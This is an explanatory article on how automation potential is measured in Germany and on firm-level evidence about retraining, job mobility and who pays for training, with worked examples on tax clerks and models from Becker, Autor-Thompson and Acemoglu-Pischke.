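# Upskilling and job mobility as responses to automation: what the firm-level evidence shows

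## What do automation potential, upskilling and job mobility mean, and how are they measured?

When software or a machine can do part of a job, the firm can retrain the people who do it, move them to other work, hire people who already have the skills it now needs, or let staff go. Workers can also choose to take a course or leave. Automation potential is the share of an occupation's core tasks that existing technology could perform, whether or not any firm uses it. Upskilling is training for more demanding work in the same occupation, and job mobility is a move to another job in the same firm, to another employer or to another occupation. Whether automation potential drives both upskilling and job mobility, as is commonly claimed, depends a good deal on how one measures each of them.

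The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, runs an online tool called the Job-Futuromat that rates the automation potential of about 4,000 occupations. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports its ratings for four occupations in tax offices: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors. Tax offices still employ clerks, but the clerks' rating is 100% because their core work of bookkeeping, payroll, VAT filing and record management follows fixed rules, and accounting software already supported all of it before generative AI arrived.

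### How the rating works

The data come from BERUFENET, the Employment Agency's database of occupations. Occupational experts use training regulations and job advertisements to list each occupation's tasks, separating the core tasks that shape it from those that only some jobs include. For a baker, according to IAB's *Frequently Asked Questions (F.A.Q.)*, making dough is a core task and decorating cakes is not. Three coders then independently research each task and decide whether a computer or computer-controlled machine already on the market could do it fully automatically. Dengler (2019), in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*, told a commission of the German parliament that driving a train counted as automatable in the 2016 round, but driving a bus or lorry did not, because self-driving road vehicles were still being tested.

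The rating itself is a simple fraction:

automation potential = (automatable core tasks ÷ all core tasks) × 100

In *Sachsen-Anhalt im Strukturwandel*, Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026) illustrate the scoring with two real typing occupations. A shorthand typist has two core tasks, general office work and fast shorthand. The coders judged both automatable, so the score is 100%. An audio typist has four core tasks. The coders judged office work and transcribing recordings automatable, but not typing at either of two speeds, so the score is 50%. Employment statistics combine the two occupations, and the group gets their simple average, 75%. A score based on two core tasks can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so changing one judgement moves it by 50 percentage points. Other occupations in the same segment have up to 22 core tasks, and there one judgement matters much less. Kropp and colleagues concede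 that individual ratings are open to criticism. For instance, "packing" is a single entry in the task list, though it may mean something different to a confectionery worker than to a docker. They defend the measure in the aggregate, where it broadly agrees with other researchers' indices.

The formula also gives every core task equal weight, however often people perform it. In an invented occupation with ten core tasks, eight of them automatable, the automation potential is 80%. But if the other two tasks fill half the working week, only 50% of the working time is automatable. The Job-Futuromat lets users correct for this with sliders that weight each task from zero (never done) to one (done constantly). If the two non-automatable tasks are set to 1 and the eight automatable ones to 0.25, automatable work makes up two of four units of weight, or 50%. IAB's written formula for the sliders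 divides by the number of tasks instead of the sum of the weights, which would give 20%. That is probably a slip in the description, because IAB also explains that the sliders make no difference when every task is automatable, which is true only if the formula divides by the sum of the weights.

The tax clerk's 100% therefore does not depend on the equal-weights assumption, because the score is the same however a clerk divides the day among the listed core tasks. It can fall only if the clerk also does work outside the core list that no machine can do. The doubt about this rating is whether the handful of listed tasks, drawn from training regulations and job advertisements, covers what clerks in a small office spend their time on.

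Researchers began counting tasks in this way in response to earlier studies that asked experts whether whole occupations could disappear. Dengler and Matthes (2018), in *The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market*, compared the two approaches using German data for 2013 and about 8,000 tasks. They found 47% of employees at risk if technology replaces entire occupations, which was close to the alarming estimates of the time. The share fell to 15% when they assumed that technology replaces only certain tasks. IAB counts an occupation as highly automatable if technology could do roughly 70% or more of its tasks, and it counts employees in such an occupation as at risk even if their employer has bought no such technology.

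IAB repeats the exercise every three years, and a score can change between rounds because new technology makes an old task automatable or because the occupation itself changes. Dengler gives the example of nursing, where automation potential fell between 2013 and 2016 because administrative work, which is easy to automate, had become a smaller part of the job. A low score may therefore reflect an adjustment that has already happened, which makes it harder to use the score to predict adjustment. The ratings in use in 2026 still describe the technology of 2022, so they leave out any capabilities language models have gained since then.

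### Potential, adoption and what happens to jobs

Adoption is a firm's actual use of a technology, and it can trail automation potential by years. Firms leave automatable tasks to people where human work is cheaper, more flexible or of better quality, and sometimes laws or ethical objections prevent automation. The tax offices illustrate this gap. In the survey that Brüll and colleagues ran between November 2024 and April 2025, more than two thirds of firms with up to three employees never used generative AI. Among firms with more than eleven employees, 39% never used it and nearly 24% used it often or always. The comparison is loose because the clerks' automation rating rests mainly on older accounting software, which most offices presumably have. Two offices with identical staff and identical automation potential can thus differ completely in what they have adopted, and a study that uses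 only data on their employees' occupations will treat them as the same.

Even where a firm adopts the technology, the effect on jobs is uncertain. Employers have had trouble finding tax clerks for years, although the occupation's automation potential is put at 100%. Across German occupations, Dengler and Matthes found that employment fell or grew more slowly where automation potential was high, though some highly automatable occupations grew anyway and were short of skilled people. By contrast, IAB's more recent *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) found that, for most workers, full-time employment since 2022 had grown faster in occupations more exposed to AI than in those less exposed. Growth was almost 6 percentage points higher among people aged 30 to 39 and about 5 points higher among those aged 40 to 64. Among those aged 20 to 29, employment fell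 by 1.2 points more in the more exposed occupations. That gap has widened over time but is not statistically significant, and IAB's researchers attribute most of the decline among the young to the weak economy. The two findings can both be right, because AI exposure and the Job-Futuromat score are different indices and the studies cover different periods. But neither index is enough to tell whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall, let alone by how much.

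Across Germany, the share of employees in highly automatable occupations rose from about 15% in 2013 to about 25% in 2016. It then rose from 34% in 2019 to 38% in 2022, according to Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus (2024), in *Consequences of technological change for the labour market*. This potential has not turned directly into job losses, and Kropp and colleagues note that nobody has so far observed the mass job losses that some predicted from digitalisation. Dengler interprets the rise to 2016 as showing that employees' tasks were changing more slowly than the technology that could take them over.

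### People in the same occupation

When automation potential is scored by occupation, everyone in the occupation gets the same score. But one tax clerk may enter invoices all day while another trains apprentices and deals with difficult clients. Better bookkeeping software threatens the second clerk less, and that clerk may also have a different reason to take a course. If such differences are large, a study that relates occupation scores to training will miss much of the relevant variation between workers.

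Automation risk seems to vary widely among workers in the same occupation. *Training, Automation, and Wages* (Falck, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures it using the tasks reported by each of over 90,000 workers in 37 countries. Of the occupations examined, food preparation assistants had the highest average risk and production and service managers the lowest, but one assistant in twenty had a risk as low as the average manager's. This measure is more detailed, but it relies on workers' descriptions of their own jobs, whereas the Job-Futuromat relies on coders and a fixed list.

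Occupations also change from the inside over time. In a research brief on tasks and wages, IAB (2026) traced the share of routine tasks, such as data entry and standard bookings, in the work of West German men. It fell by 7.8 percentage points between 1985 and 2006. Changes within occupations account for 5.8 points of that, and only 2.0 points came from men moving into less routine occupations. Between 2012 and 2018 the balance was different: of a fall of 2.6 points, 1.4 came from moves between occupations and 1.2 from change within them. So for two decades most of the adjustment took place where a count of occupational moves would have registered nothing. (The brief leaves out women, because relatively few were employed in the 1980s and the survey samples were too small.)

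### Kinds of training and kinds of move

Upskilling means learning new skills within an occupation, as when a clerk learns to check the output of new software, while reskilling means training for a different one, such as nursing. Either counts as retraining when the reason for it is that tasks have changed. Most of the evidence concerns continuing training, meaning courses and instruction for people already in employment. Apprenticeships are a separate category because they prepare newcomers for an occupation. A firm can cut apprenticeships while expanding continuing training, or the reverse, so a study that counts only apprentices provides little evidence of how a firm treats its existing staff.

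Training can also be classified by who pays for it. It is firm-sponsored if the employer supports it with money or paid working time, and self-financed if the worker bears the cost. The distinction is not always clear in practice. In the survey that Falck and colleagues used, employers financed 68.9% of job training "fully or partly", which could include both paying for a long course and paying only for a textbook.

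Surveys seldom measure upskilling directly. They record whether someone took part in training, and the result depends on the question. Falck and colleagues counted organised on-the-job sessions and other job-related training over twelve months, and found that 54.6% of workers had taken part, typically for about four days. The German household panel behind IAB's brief covers the previous three years, so the two surveys' rates are not directly comparable. The content of the courses is also often unknown. When interviewers in Germany did ask, 12% of respondents named computers or software as their main field of training, but 10% named safety, which includes first aid. First-aid courses count as training, though they are hardly a response to automation.

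Job mobility raises a similar problem. A clerk can move to another job in the same office, to another employer, or to another occupation, and one move can be two of these at once. If a clerk qualifies as a certified tax assistant and stays with the firm, the promotion counts as a change of occupation in the most detailed German classification, which gives clerks and assistants separate codes, but not in a coarser one that groups them together. The coarser classification thus misses a move that advocates of upskilling recommend. Differences in occupational mobility between studies may partly reflect how finely they classify occupations.

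A separation is the end of a worker's employment with a firm, through dismissal, quitting or retirement. It is part of a job move only if the worker then takes another job.

### Where the evidence comes from

Employer surveys are the usual source on adoption, since someone in the firm knows what it has bought. For *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?*, Genz, Gregory and colleagues (2021) used telephone interviews with managers at 2,032 German establishments in 2016. The managers estimated what percentage of their equipment fell into each level, from manually controlled tools through computers and industrial robots to systems that run themselves, both for 2016 and, from memory, for 2011. Each firm's figures are one person's estimates. A business that automated in 2012 and closed in 2014 could not be surveyed, so the data miss some of the cases in which workers may have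 fared worst. Researchers can also use such surveys to ask how many employees a firm trains and what it plans to do next, but not to follow people who leave. Many of these surveys also leave out tax advisors, because standard firm datasets typically exclude the liberal professions, a German category that includes tax advisors, lawyers and doctors. Brüll and colleagues therefore used the official register of tax advisors for their own survey.

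Researchers track workers by linking firms to administrative records. Genz and colleagues matched their establishments to the social security histories of the 172,714 people who worked there in 2011, which let them distinguish those who stayed from those who moved to other firms or became unemployed. The records show wages, occupations and days in work for every employer in the country. They exclude the self-employed and civil servants, so a clerk who quits to open a bookkeeping business disappears from the data. They also often do not show whether the worker or the firm ended the job. If separations rise after a firm automates, the firm may have dismissed clerks it no longer needed, or competitors may have hired away clerks who had just learned the new system. Later unemployment makes dismissal more likely but does not prove it. Such records also generally contain little information about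 courses or daily tasks, so for its brief IAB had to combine a worker survey for tasks, administrative data for wages and occupations, and the household panel for training.

Worker surveys capture information that the registers miss, including courses that people paid for themselves. Their weakness is usually that they don't follow the same people over time. If trained workers have less automatable jobs, a single interview can't show whether the training changed the job or whether people in such jobs get more training to begin with. Repeat interviews help, but many participants drop out. Of the 5,379 Germans in the original sample that Falck and colleagues drew on, 3,263 took part again about three and a half years later, and they were a slightly higher-achieving group. Workers may also have only a vague idea of what technology their employer has adopted. Some newer projects therefore combine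 data from workers and employers. For one of them, DiWaBe 2.0, Germany's federal institute for vocational training (BIBB) and its partners interviewed about 9,800 employees in 2024 and linked the answers to information from their employers.

Experiments test causation directly, though they often answer a narrower question. In an information experiment, researchers tell a randomly chosen group a fact and compare its later answers with those of the rest. Brüll and colleagues showed some tax advisors the Job-Futuromat ratings and then asked what they planned for their firms. Because the advisors who saw the ratings were chosen at random, a difference in the answers comes from the information. However, the software in their offices had not changed, so this is the effect of learning the ratings rather than of automation itself. The answers also describe plans to train staff, which may not lead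 to actual training.

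## How does a change in tasks create a need for retraining?

When software takes over a task, the person who used to do it needs to know less, at least in that job. They need retraining only if other work fills the freed time and they can't yet do that work well enough. Automating a task may therefore create less need for retraining than expected, or none.

### From an automated task to a skill gap

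Suppose a tax clerk spends 50% of the week entering invoices, 30% checking accounts for errors and 20% dealing with clients. The office then buys software that reads and books the invoices. If the clerk stays full-time and the other two tasks expand in proportion, checking takes up 60% of the week and client work 40%. Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026), in *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, model this change in the task mix and allow for a further shift towards tasks that complement the technology, such as monitoring and coordination. If the software also doubles checking relative to client work, the clerk spends 75% of the week on checking and 25% on client work.

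In their model, each task requires a fixed set of skills, and a job's demand for a skill is the share of the work that needs it. A skill loses importance if people used it mainly in tasks that machines now do, and gains importance if the growing tasks rely on it. The clerk needs client skills for 20% of the week before the software arrives, and for 40% or only 25% afterwards, depending on how much checking the software requires. What the clerk should learn therefore depends partly on how the office reorganises, which automation potential does not measure.

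The technology may also bring new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over people's work, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks for people appear. In their account, new tasks always raise the demand for labour. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. But their account covers labour as a whole, and the people who get the new tasks need not be the ones who lost the old ones. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples of new work, and few tax clerks will become data scientists through workplace training. For retraining, the new tasks that matter most are probably smaller ones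 added to the clerk's existing job, such as setting up the software and correcting its mistakes.

Supervising a machine can take more or less skill than the original task. A clerk who reviews automatic bookings has to recognise an unusual tax case, which takes more knowledge than typing in a standard one. If the clerk only has to confirm that two totals agree, the review takes less. Ravindran (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, divides jobs into those where AI does most of the skilled work and the person mainly validates the results, and those where the person stays in charge and uses AI as a tool. Validation is the less demanding role only if someone without the original skill can spot the errors.

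Whether there is a skill gap also depends on who holds the job. In Freund's (2026) model, workers have different sets of task-specific skills, so the same change in an occupation can help one worker and harm another. Data on these skills are scarce, and researchers mostly study what jobs require instead.

### Expert tasks and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two American occupations that computers transformed after 1980. Both did a lot of routine work that software could take over. For accounting clerks, this was mostly the easier part of the job, such as basic bookkeeping, and the problem-solving remained. For inventory clerks, it was the more demanding part, leaving mostly counting, stocking and weighing.

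Between 1980 and 2018 the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by treating expertise as a barrier to entry. In their model, workers can do only tasks that require no more expertise than they have, and everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. If machines take over the hardest tasks, less expert people qualify for the job, more of them enter, and pay falls. If machines take over the easier tasks, more of the job is work that few people can do, so pay rises while employment falls relative to other occupations. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its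 value once GPS arrived. There are now many more drivers, and they earn less.

Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, counting a word as expert if it is rare and belongs to a predictable field. Relative wages rose and employment fell in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, while the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks. They concede another possible explanation for the accounting clerks, that more productive clerks met the demand for bookkeeping with fewer people.

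The accounting clerks' history doesn't establish that workers upskilled successfully. The model contains no training, because each worker has a fixed level of expertise. Taken literally, it implies that existing clerks need none, since anyone in the occupation can already do its hardest task. Training is needed only if we drop that assumption, as is reasonable for offices where some clerks only ever enter invoices. The wage figures don't show whether clerks upskilled either, because they describe an occupation over 38 years, during which most of its members must have changed. Average pay could have risen because clerks learned harder work, or because the less skilled left and better-qualified people took their place.

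Firms also choose which tasks to automate, and their choice tends to reduce the need for training. *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (Feng and Graetz, 2020) distinguishes how hard it is to build a machine to do a task from how much training a person needs to do it. If machines for two tasks are equally hard to build, firms in the model automate the task that needs more training. An earlier working paper, *Rise of the Machines* (Feng and Graetz, 2015), attributes this to the higher cost of trained labour. Suppose a machine for either task costs €35,000 a year, an untrained worker costs €30,000 and a trained one €45,000. The firm would save €10,000 a year by automating the trained worker's task but lose €5,000 by automating the untrained worker's.

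This could explain why factories had automated arguably more complex assembly tasks when the working paper appeared, while fast-food kitchens still relied on people even though machines could already do the work. Bookkeeping is an obvious target by the same reasoning, since people need years to master arithmetic, which is trivial for computers. The working paper also describes how automation can leave workers with tasks that take almost no training. Warehouse workers once had to learn how to store goods so that they could find them again. In online retailers' warehouses, software now organises the storage, and workers carry, shelve and pack by following instructions on a handheld device.

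The working paper uses US data for 1971 and 2008 and measures training requirements by how long a typical worker takes to become proficient. Between those years, training requirements fell on average in occupations that had initially needed an intermediate amount of training, but showed no average change in those that had needed very little or a great deal. The 2020 article finds that training requirements and engineering complexity account for much of US job polarisation (the decline of middle-wage jobs relative to high-wage and low-wage ones) between 1980 and 2008.

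*Rise of the Machines* (Feng and Graetz) and *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson) both find that wages do worse where jobs become easier. But *Rise of the Machines* finds slower employment growth in occupations whose training requirements fell more, whereas *Expertise* finds faster growth where expertise fell. This is likely because *Expertise* also accounts for the number of tasks, and occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink. If automation both simplifies an occupation and removes much of its work, employment may fall even though more people now qualify for it. The papers also use different measures. *Rise of the Machines* uses the time a job takes to learn and *Expertise* uses how uncommon the words in its description are, so the first can fall without the second.

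### The same job, automated twice

Suppose a hypothetical 40-hour job consists of 20 hours of routine work, which anyone can learn in a few days, and 20 hours of expert work, which takes two years to learn. A new system then takes over 16 hours of either the routine work or the expert work.

| Hours per week | Before | After automating routine work | After automating expert work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
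| Routine work | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Expert work | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Expert share | 50% | 83% | 17% |

Automation potential is 40% in both cases when tasks are weighted by hours. A hypothetical office with five such jobs, or 200 hours of work a week, illustrates who needs training. Its staff have specialised. Two clerks do only expert work, two do only routine work, and the fifth does half of each.

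If the system takes over routine hours, the office is left with 100 hours of expert work and 20 of routine work a week. The two expert clerks and the fifth clerk can do all of it, so nobody needs retraining, and the two routine clerks have no work. The office gains from training them only if it attracts more business. It would need two thirds more work to keep all five clerks busy, for a total of 200 hours a week, about 167 of them expert. The three clerks who can do expert work would cover at most 120 of those hours. The remaining 47 expert hours are more than one full-time job, so both routine clerks would have to learn at least some of the expert work, unless the office hired someone who already knew it.

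If the system takes over expert hours instead, 20 hours of expert work and 100 of routine work remain. The expert clerks can learn the routine work in days, and nobody needs the two-year training even if business grows. The expert clerks bear the loss, because most of what they learned is no longer useful in this office. They may want to retrain for another occupation, but their current employer would gain little from that.

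Even when a job comes to require more expertise, a firm needs to upskill its staff only if it has more expert work than its trained staff can do. That depends partly on how much the business grows and how the office divided its work before automation. Automating the expert part of a job can still leave workers needing to reskill, even if the firm doesn't need them to, which is one reason it is hard to decide who should pay.

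### Complements and substitutes

Economists summarise these opposing effects by asking whether technology raises or lowers the return to training. Let *Y* be a firm's output, *T* the training of its employees and *G* its use of technology. Technology and training are substitutes if

∂²*Y* / ∂*T*∂*G* < 0

and complements if this cross-derivative is positive. The expression measures how the extra output from a little more training changes as the firm uses more technology. In the simple case

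*Y* = *aT* + *bG* + *cTG*

the return to training is *a* + *cG*, so everything depends on the sign of *c*. Suppose that a course enables a clerk to complete six more tax returns a month in an office without software. If the same course adds only two returns once the office has software, the two are substitutes. If it adds nine, they are complements.

Substitutes in this sense can both be useful. The course still adds two returns, and the software may add many more. But the firm has less reason to pay for the course than before. If it trains only up to the point where another hour just covers its cost, it will train less, other things being equal.

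In *Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training*, Brunello, Rückert and colleagues (2023) explain why adopting digital technology could raise or lower a firm's spending on training. Spending could rise because introducing the technology requires retraining and reorganisation. It could fall because the remaining tasks need fewer skills, because the firm has automated the tasks that took most training, or because it hires programmers instead of teaching its own people to code. A firm may also rely more on temporary staff, who typically get less training. Their estimates suggest that the technology substitutes for training, so spending falls. Spending can also fall without any change in the return to training, because digital firms may use more online courses, which tend to be cheaper. Employees could then learn as much as before even though the firm spends less.

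The measured effect of automation on training can also depend on when it is measured. An office might send everyone on a software course in the year it adopts the software and then train less than it used to, because the remaining work is simple. A study of the first year would find a rise in training, while a study of the fifth year would find a fall.

### What Danish firms asked for after they automated

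To find out whether existing jobs change, Hellsten and colleagues matched Danish firms' machinery investments between 2008 and 2021 to their job advertisements and to administrative records on their workers. They counted a firm as automating in the year of its largest machinery investment if that investment was more than four times the firm's average and above €15,000. By that rule, 4,982 firms automated, or 31% of the sample. Their stock of machinery roughly doubled between three years before that investment and three years after it. Import records suggest that most of the equipment they bought could work autonomously, as industrial robots do. The study therefore covers actual adoption, but of machinery more than office software.

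The researchers used language models to extract skill requirements from the advertisements and sort them into three groups. Soft skills include communication and working independently. High-complexity hard skills, such as engineering and finance, usually require a university-level education, while low-complexity ones, such as administration and customer support, do not. The final sample contains 58,728 advertisements from automating firms.

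A firm's overall demand for a skill can change because it advertises for different occupations or because it asks for different skills in the same occupation. Let *w* be an occupation's share of the advertisements and *s* the skill's share of all the requirements listed for that occupation, both before automation. The change in overall demand is then

Σ Δ*w* · *s* + Σ *w* · Δ*s* + Σ Δ*w* · Δ*s*

where Σ means adding up over all occupations. The part with Δ*w* alone comes from a different mix of occupations, the part with Δ*s* alone from changes within occupations, and the part with both from the two happening together. As an invented example, let a firm place half its advertisements for managers and half for machine operators, with soft skills making up 60% of the requirements for managers and 40% for operators. Later, managers account for 60% of the advertisements and soft skills for 70%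 of their requirements, while nothing changes for operators. The overall share of soft skills rises from 50% to 58%. Of those 8 points, 2 come from the mix, 5 from the change in what the firm asks of managers, and 1 from both at once.

Changes within occupations made up between 14% and 39% of the total adjustment in the Danish advertisements from the three years before automation to the three years after. This total adds the sizes of the components regardless of sign, so increases and decreases do not cancel out. The share was lowest for high-complexity hard skills among managers and professionals, and highest for low-complexity hard skills among administrative and service workers. Existing jobs do change, but most of the adjustment in every group came from a changing mix of occupations, either alone or in combination with changes within them.

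Even these percentages may overstate what automation did to existing jobs. They come from comparing the same firms before and after, so they include changes that would have happened anyway. The occupational categories are also fairly broad, so some switches between specialised jobs count as changes within an occupation.

Hellsten and colleagues compared firms that had automated with firms that would do so later, to isolate the effect of automation. Among managers and professionals, the share of soft skills in the requirements rose by about 8 percentage points. This can happen in their model even if machines take over few of these people's own tasks, because new equipment can give them more to coordinate. The result holds under stricter and looser definitions of an investment spike, but not when the researchers identify automation by firms' direct imports of machinery.

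The skills advertised for production workers and elementary occupations did not change significantly. Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer of these workers. Across all occupations, employment at automating firms was about 8% lower on average after they automated, and separations did not rise.

The skills requested in job advertisements changed most clearly for managers and professionals, but these workers did not take significantly more training courses. Their average labour-market experience rose by 1%, a weak result that would fit firms relying on experienced people instead of teaching soft skills. Among production and elementary workers, whose advertised skills barely changed, training rose by about 5 courses per 100 workers, from nearly 50.

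Hellsten and colleagues interpret that rise as firms preparing their existing workers for the new machines. This is plausible because the skill categories come from research on professional jobs and may not capture the skills needed to operate a machine. Metalwork and welding were among the most common courses in the year after automation, though transport courses were the largest group, at 23%. But the register covers only publicly funded courses and doesn't record whether the employer or the worker initiated them, so some workers may have been preparing to leave.

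The number of courses per worker can also rise because these firms had fewer workers after they automated. If 100 workers take 50 courses a year and the workforce shrinks to 92 while the number of courses stays the same, participation rises from 50 to about 54 courses per 100 workers. This would account for most of the measured increase if production employment fell by about as much as total employment and the people the firms did not hire would have taken few courses.

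## When does a firm pay for retraining, and when is it left to the worker?

Even when a clerk's changed tasks require new skills, the firm may gain too little from a course to pay for it. The firm profits only while the clerk stays, and only to the extent that the clerk's extra output exceeds any rise in pay. The decision also depends heavily on whether the course teaches general skills that are useful at many employers, such as knowledge of tax law, or firm-specific skills that are useful only at the current one, such as knowing an office's filing system.

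### Becker's argument

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, argued that in a competitive labour market workers bear the cost of general training themselves. In such a market, firms bid for workers until each worker earns as much as they add to output. If a course makes a clerk more productive by the same amount at every office, rival offices will offer that much more pay, and the clerk's own office has to match them. It then gets nothing back from the course. The clerk gets the entire return and so has a reason to pay, usually by accepting a lower wage during training:

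wage during training = value of the work the person could otherwise do − cost of training

The cost of training includes the work the person misses while learning. If a clerk could produce €3,000 a month and training costs €500 a month in fees and lost work, the clerk earns €2,500 until the training ends.

Earlier economists had worried that firms would train too little because competitors could poach the people they trained. Becker replied that this is a problem only if firms bear the cost. Unlike an unpatented invention, a skill can't be used without the consent of the person who has it. His example of an employer that ignored this was the American military, which largely paid for pilots' training and then paid them less than civilian employers would. It recruited pilots easily but lost many of them once they were trained. Well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots had received much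 of their training in the armed forces.

Firm-specific skills are different because other employers won't pay for them. A worker who paid for the training would lose the investment if dismissed, and a firm that paid would lose it if the worker quit. Becker concluded that the firm and the worker will share both the cost and the return. Sharing the return can even raise the firm's profit, because better pay makes workers less likely to leave. Suppose a firm-specific skill adds €2,500 to a worker's yearly output. If the firm keeps all of it and half of the trained staff leave each year, the average stay is two years and the firm collects €5,000 per person. If a yearly raise of €500 cuts departures to 30% a year, the firm collects about €6,700 per person.

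Most training in new software is probably general. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) point out in *Beyond Becker* that a skill can be useless outside an industry and still be general, as long as many firms in the industry use the same technology. By Becker's reasoning, a tax office shouldn't pay to teach its clerks a widely used accounting program unless they accept lower wages while they train.

### Why firms pay anyway

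Firms sometimes pay to teach general skills. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of American temporary-help agencies, which teach computer and typing skills before sending people to a client. The agencies pay the full cost of the teaching, though they don't pay trainees for their time, and the trainees are free to leave afterwards.

The evidence from German apprenticeships is more detailed but less clear-cut. In 1991 an apprentice cost the average training firm nearly DM 30,000 a year and did work worth about DM 12,000. Acemoglu and Pischke also calculated the cost under assumptions that make it as low as possible, doubling the value of the apprentice's work and leaving out part-time trainers' pay. Under these assumptions, firms with 500 or more employees still lost about DM 7,500 per apprentice a year, but the average firm gained about DM 5,400. The figures are therefore strong evidence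 only that large firms pay for apprentices' training.

Loewenstein and Spletzer used an American survey that recorded who paid for training. Employers often paid even for courses at business schools and vocational institutes. General training raised wages more if a previous employer had paid for it than if the current one had, which is consistent with the paying firm keeping part of the return until the worker leaves. *Do Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* (1988) covers jobs whose skills were reportedly useful at other firms. Over the first two years, productivity net of training costs grew four to five times as fast as pay. If workers had financed their own training through low starting wages, the two should have grown at about the same rate. Skills described as useful elsewhere are in practice partly firm-specific, which explains some of the gap but not all of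 it.

Acemoglu and Pischke's *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999) explains such cases by dropping the assumption of a competitive labour market. Let *f*(*τ*) be the yearly output of a worker with training *τ*, and *w*(*τ*) the wage. The firm earns *f*(*τ*) − *w*(*τ*) from that worker, so further training raises its profit only if

*f*′(*τ*) > *w*′(*τ*)

A firm has reason to pay for training only if a little more of it raises a worker's output by more than it raises their pay. Acemoglu and Pischke call this a compressed wage structure. Paying workers less than they produce isn't enough. If every clerk earns €5,000 a year less than they produce, perhaps because changing jobs is inconvenient, the firm makes the same €5,000 from each clerk, trained or not. It then has no reason to train anybody, even if nobody ever leaves.

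Several things can compress wages, so that training raises a clerk's output by more than it raises their pay. When it is hard to find a new job or a new clerk, the clerk and the firm bargain over how to split the value of what the clerk produces. If the clerk gets 60% of it, training that adds €2,500 to output adds only €1,500 to the wage. Other employers may hesitate to pay for a clerk's new skills because they can't tell how much the clerk has learned. General and firm-specific skills can also reinforce each other, since a program is more useful to someone who knows what the office needs from it. Finally, if a worker would earn less than the minimum wage without it, training can raise that worker's output up to a point before the firm has to raise the wage.

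Booth and Zoega, in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, agree that wage compression makes firms more willing to pay, but show that firms may pay without it. *Does Less Wage Compression Lead to Less Training in Germany?* finds that more decentralised wage bargaining did not lead firms to offer fewer training places. Firms made up for the lower return by moving more of the training to the workplace, which reduced its net cost. Compression can also discourage workers from paying, because they get less of the return. In Acemoglu and Pischke's model, compression makes firms pay a larger share of the cost, but total training may rise or fall.

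### A course that costs €3,000

Suppose a course costs €3,000 and raises a clerk's output by €2,500 a year and the clerk's wage by €1,500. The firm keeps €1,000 a year. If the clerk quits with probability *q* at the end of each year, the expected stay is 1/*q* years. Ignoring interest, the course pays for the firm if

(2,500 − 1,500) / *q* > 3,000

which is true if the yearly chance of quitting is below one third.

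| Situation | Years of return | Firm's expected return | Gain or loss after paying for the course |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% chance of quitting each year | 3.3 | €3,333 | €333 |
| 40% chance of quitting each year | 2.5 | €2,500 | −€500 |
| Office automates the task after two years, clerk stays | 2 | €2,000 | −€1,000 |
| Office automates the task after two years, 30% chance of quitting each year | 1.7 | €1,700 | −€1,300 |

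If the office will automate the task in two years, the firm can recover at most €2,000, so the course isn't worthwhile even if no one quits.

The clerk's calculation is different because the clerk keeps the higher wage after changing jobs, provided the next employer also pays for the skill. Over ten years, the higher wage adds up to €15,000. If every office automates the task in two years, the clerk gets €3,000 and just recovers the cost of the course. But if only the present employer automates it, the clerk can take the skill to an office that still does the work by hand. Whether the clerk gains from the course therefore depends on how quickly other employers adopt the technology.

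A course can be worthwhile for a firm and a worker together even when neither would pay for it alone. Suppose a course for a clerk adds €5,000 to output over two years, well above its cost, but the firm would lose €1,000 by paying for it and the clerk would only break even. If they split the cost equally and the clerk stayed, the firm would gain €500 and the clerk €1,500. In Acemoglu and Pischke's model, however, if the two decide separately, whichever side wants more training bears the entire cost. The result is too little training, because neither side counts what the other gains. A binding agreement on wages and training would solve that problem, but the firm and the clerk would still ignore the profit that a later employer makes from the clerk's skills.

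### Where the firm and the worker part ways

Workers with more years left in their careers aren't always the ones a firm wants to train. If the task is safe from automation, training a 61-year-old clerk who will stay until retiring at 65 returns €4,000 to the firm, while training a 25-year-old who will leave after two years returns only €2,000. The firm would rather train the older clerk, even though the younger one has more to gain because they could use the skill for 40 years.

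A large firm can also spread the risk of training more easily than a small firm or an individual worker can. If it trains a hundred clerks, those who leave after a year are offset by others who stay for ten. An office with three clerks can't count on this, and a worker has only one career and can't resell a skill that turns out to be useless. But training many clerks doesn't protect a firm against automation, because new software can make the same skill obsolete for all of them at once.

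The firm usually knows better than the worker which software it will buy and when. A clerk who doesn't know that the office is about to automate may spend €3,000 on training in the hope of ten years of higher pay. Brüll and colleagues mention that misjudging which tasks machines can do may be one reason less-skilled workers take little part in training. But clerks know more than a manager about what they do all day, and probably about how easily they could learn something else.

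Workers may also lack the money for training. Banks are reluctant to lend against future wages, and a pay cut during training is hard on someone with rent to pay. Acemoglu and Pischke show that in a competitive labour market the firm won't pay either, because it can't recover the cost, so nobody gets trained. They therefore attribute firm-paid training to compressed wages rather than to workers' lack of credit.

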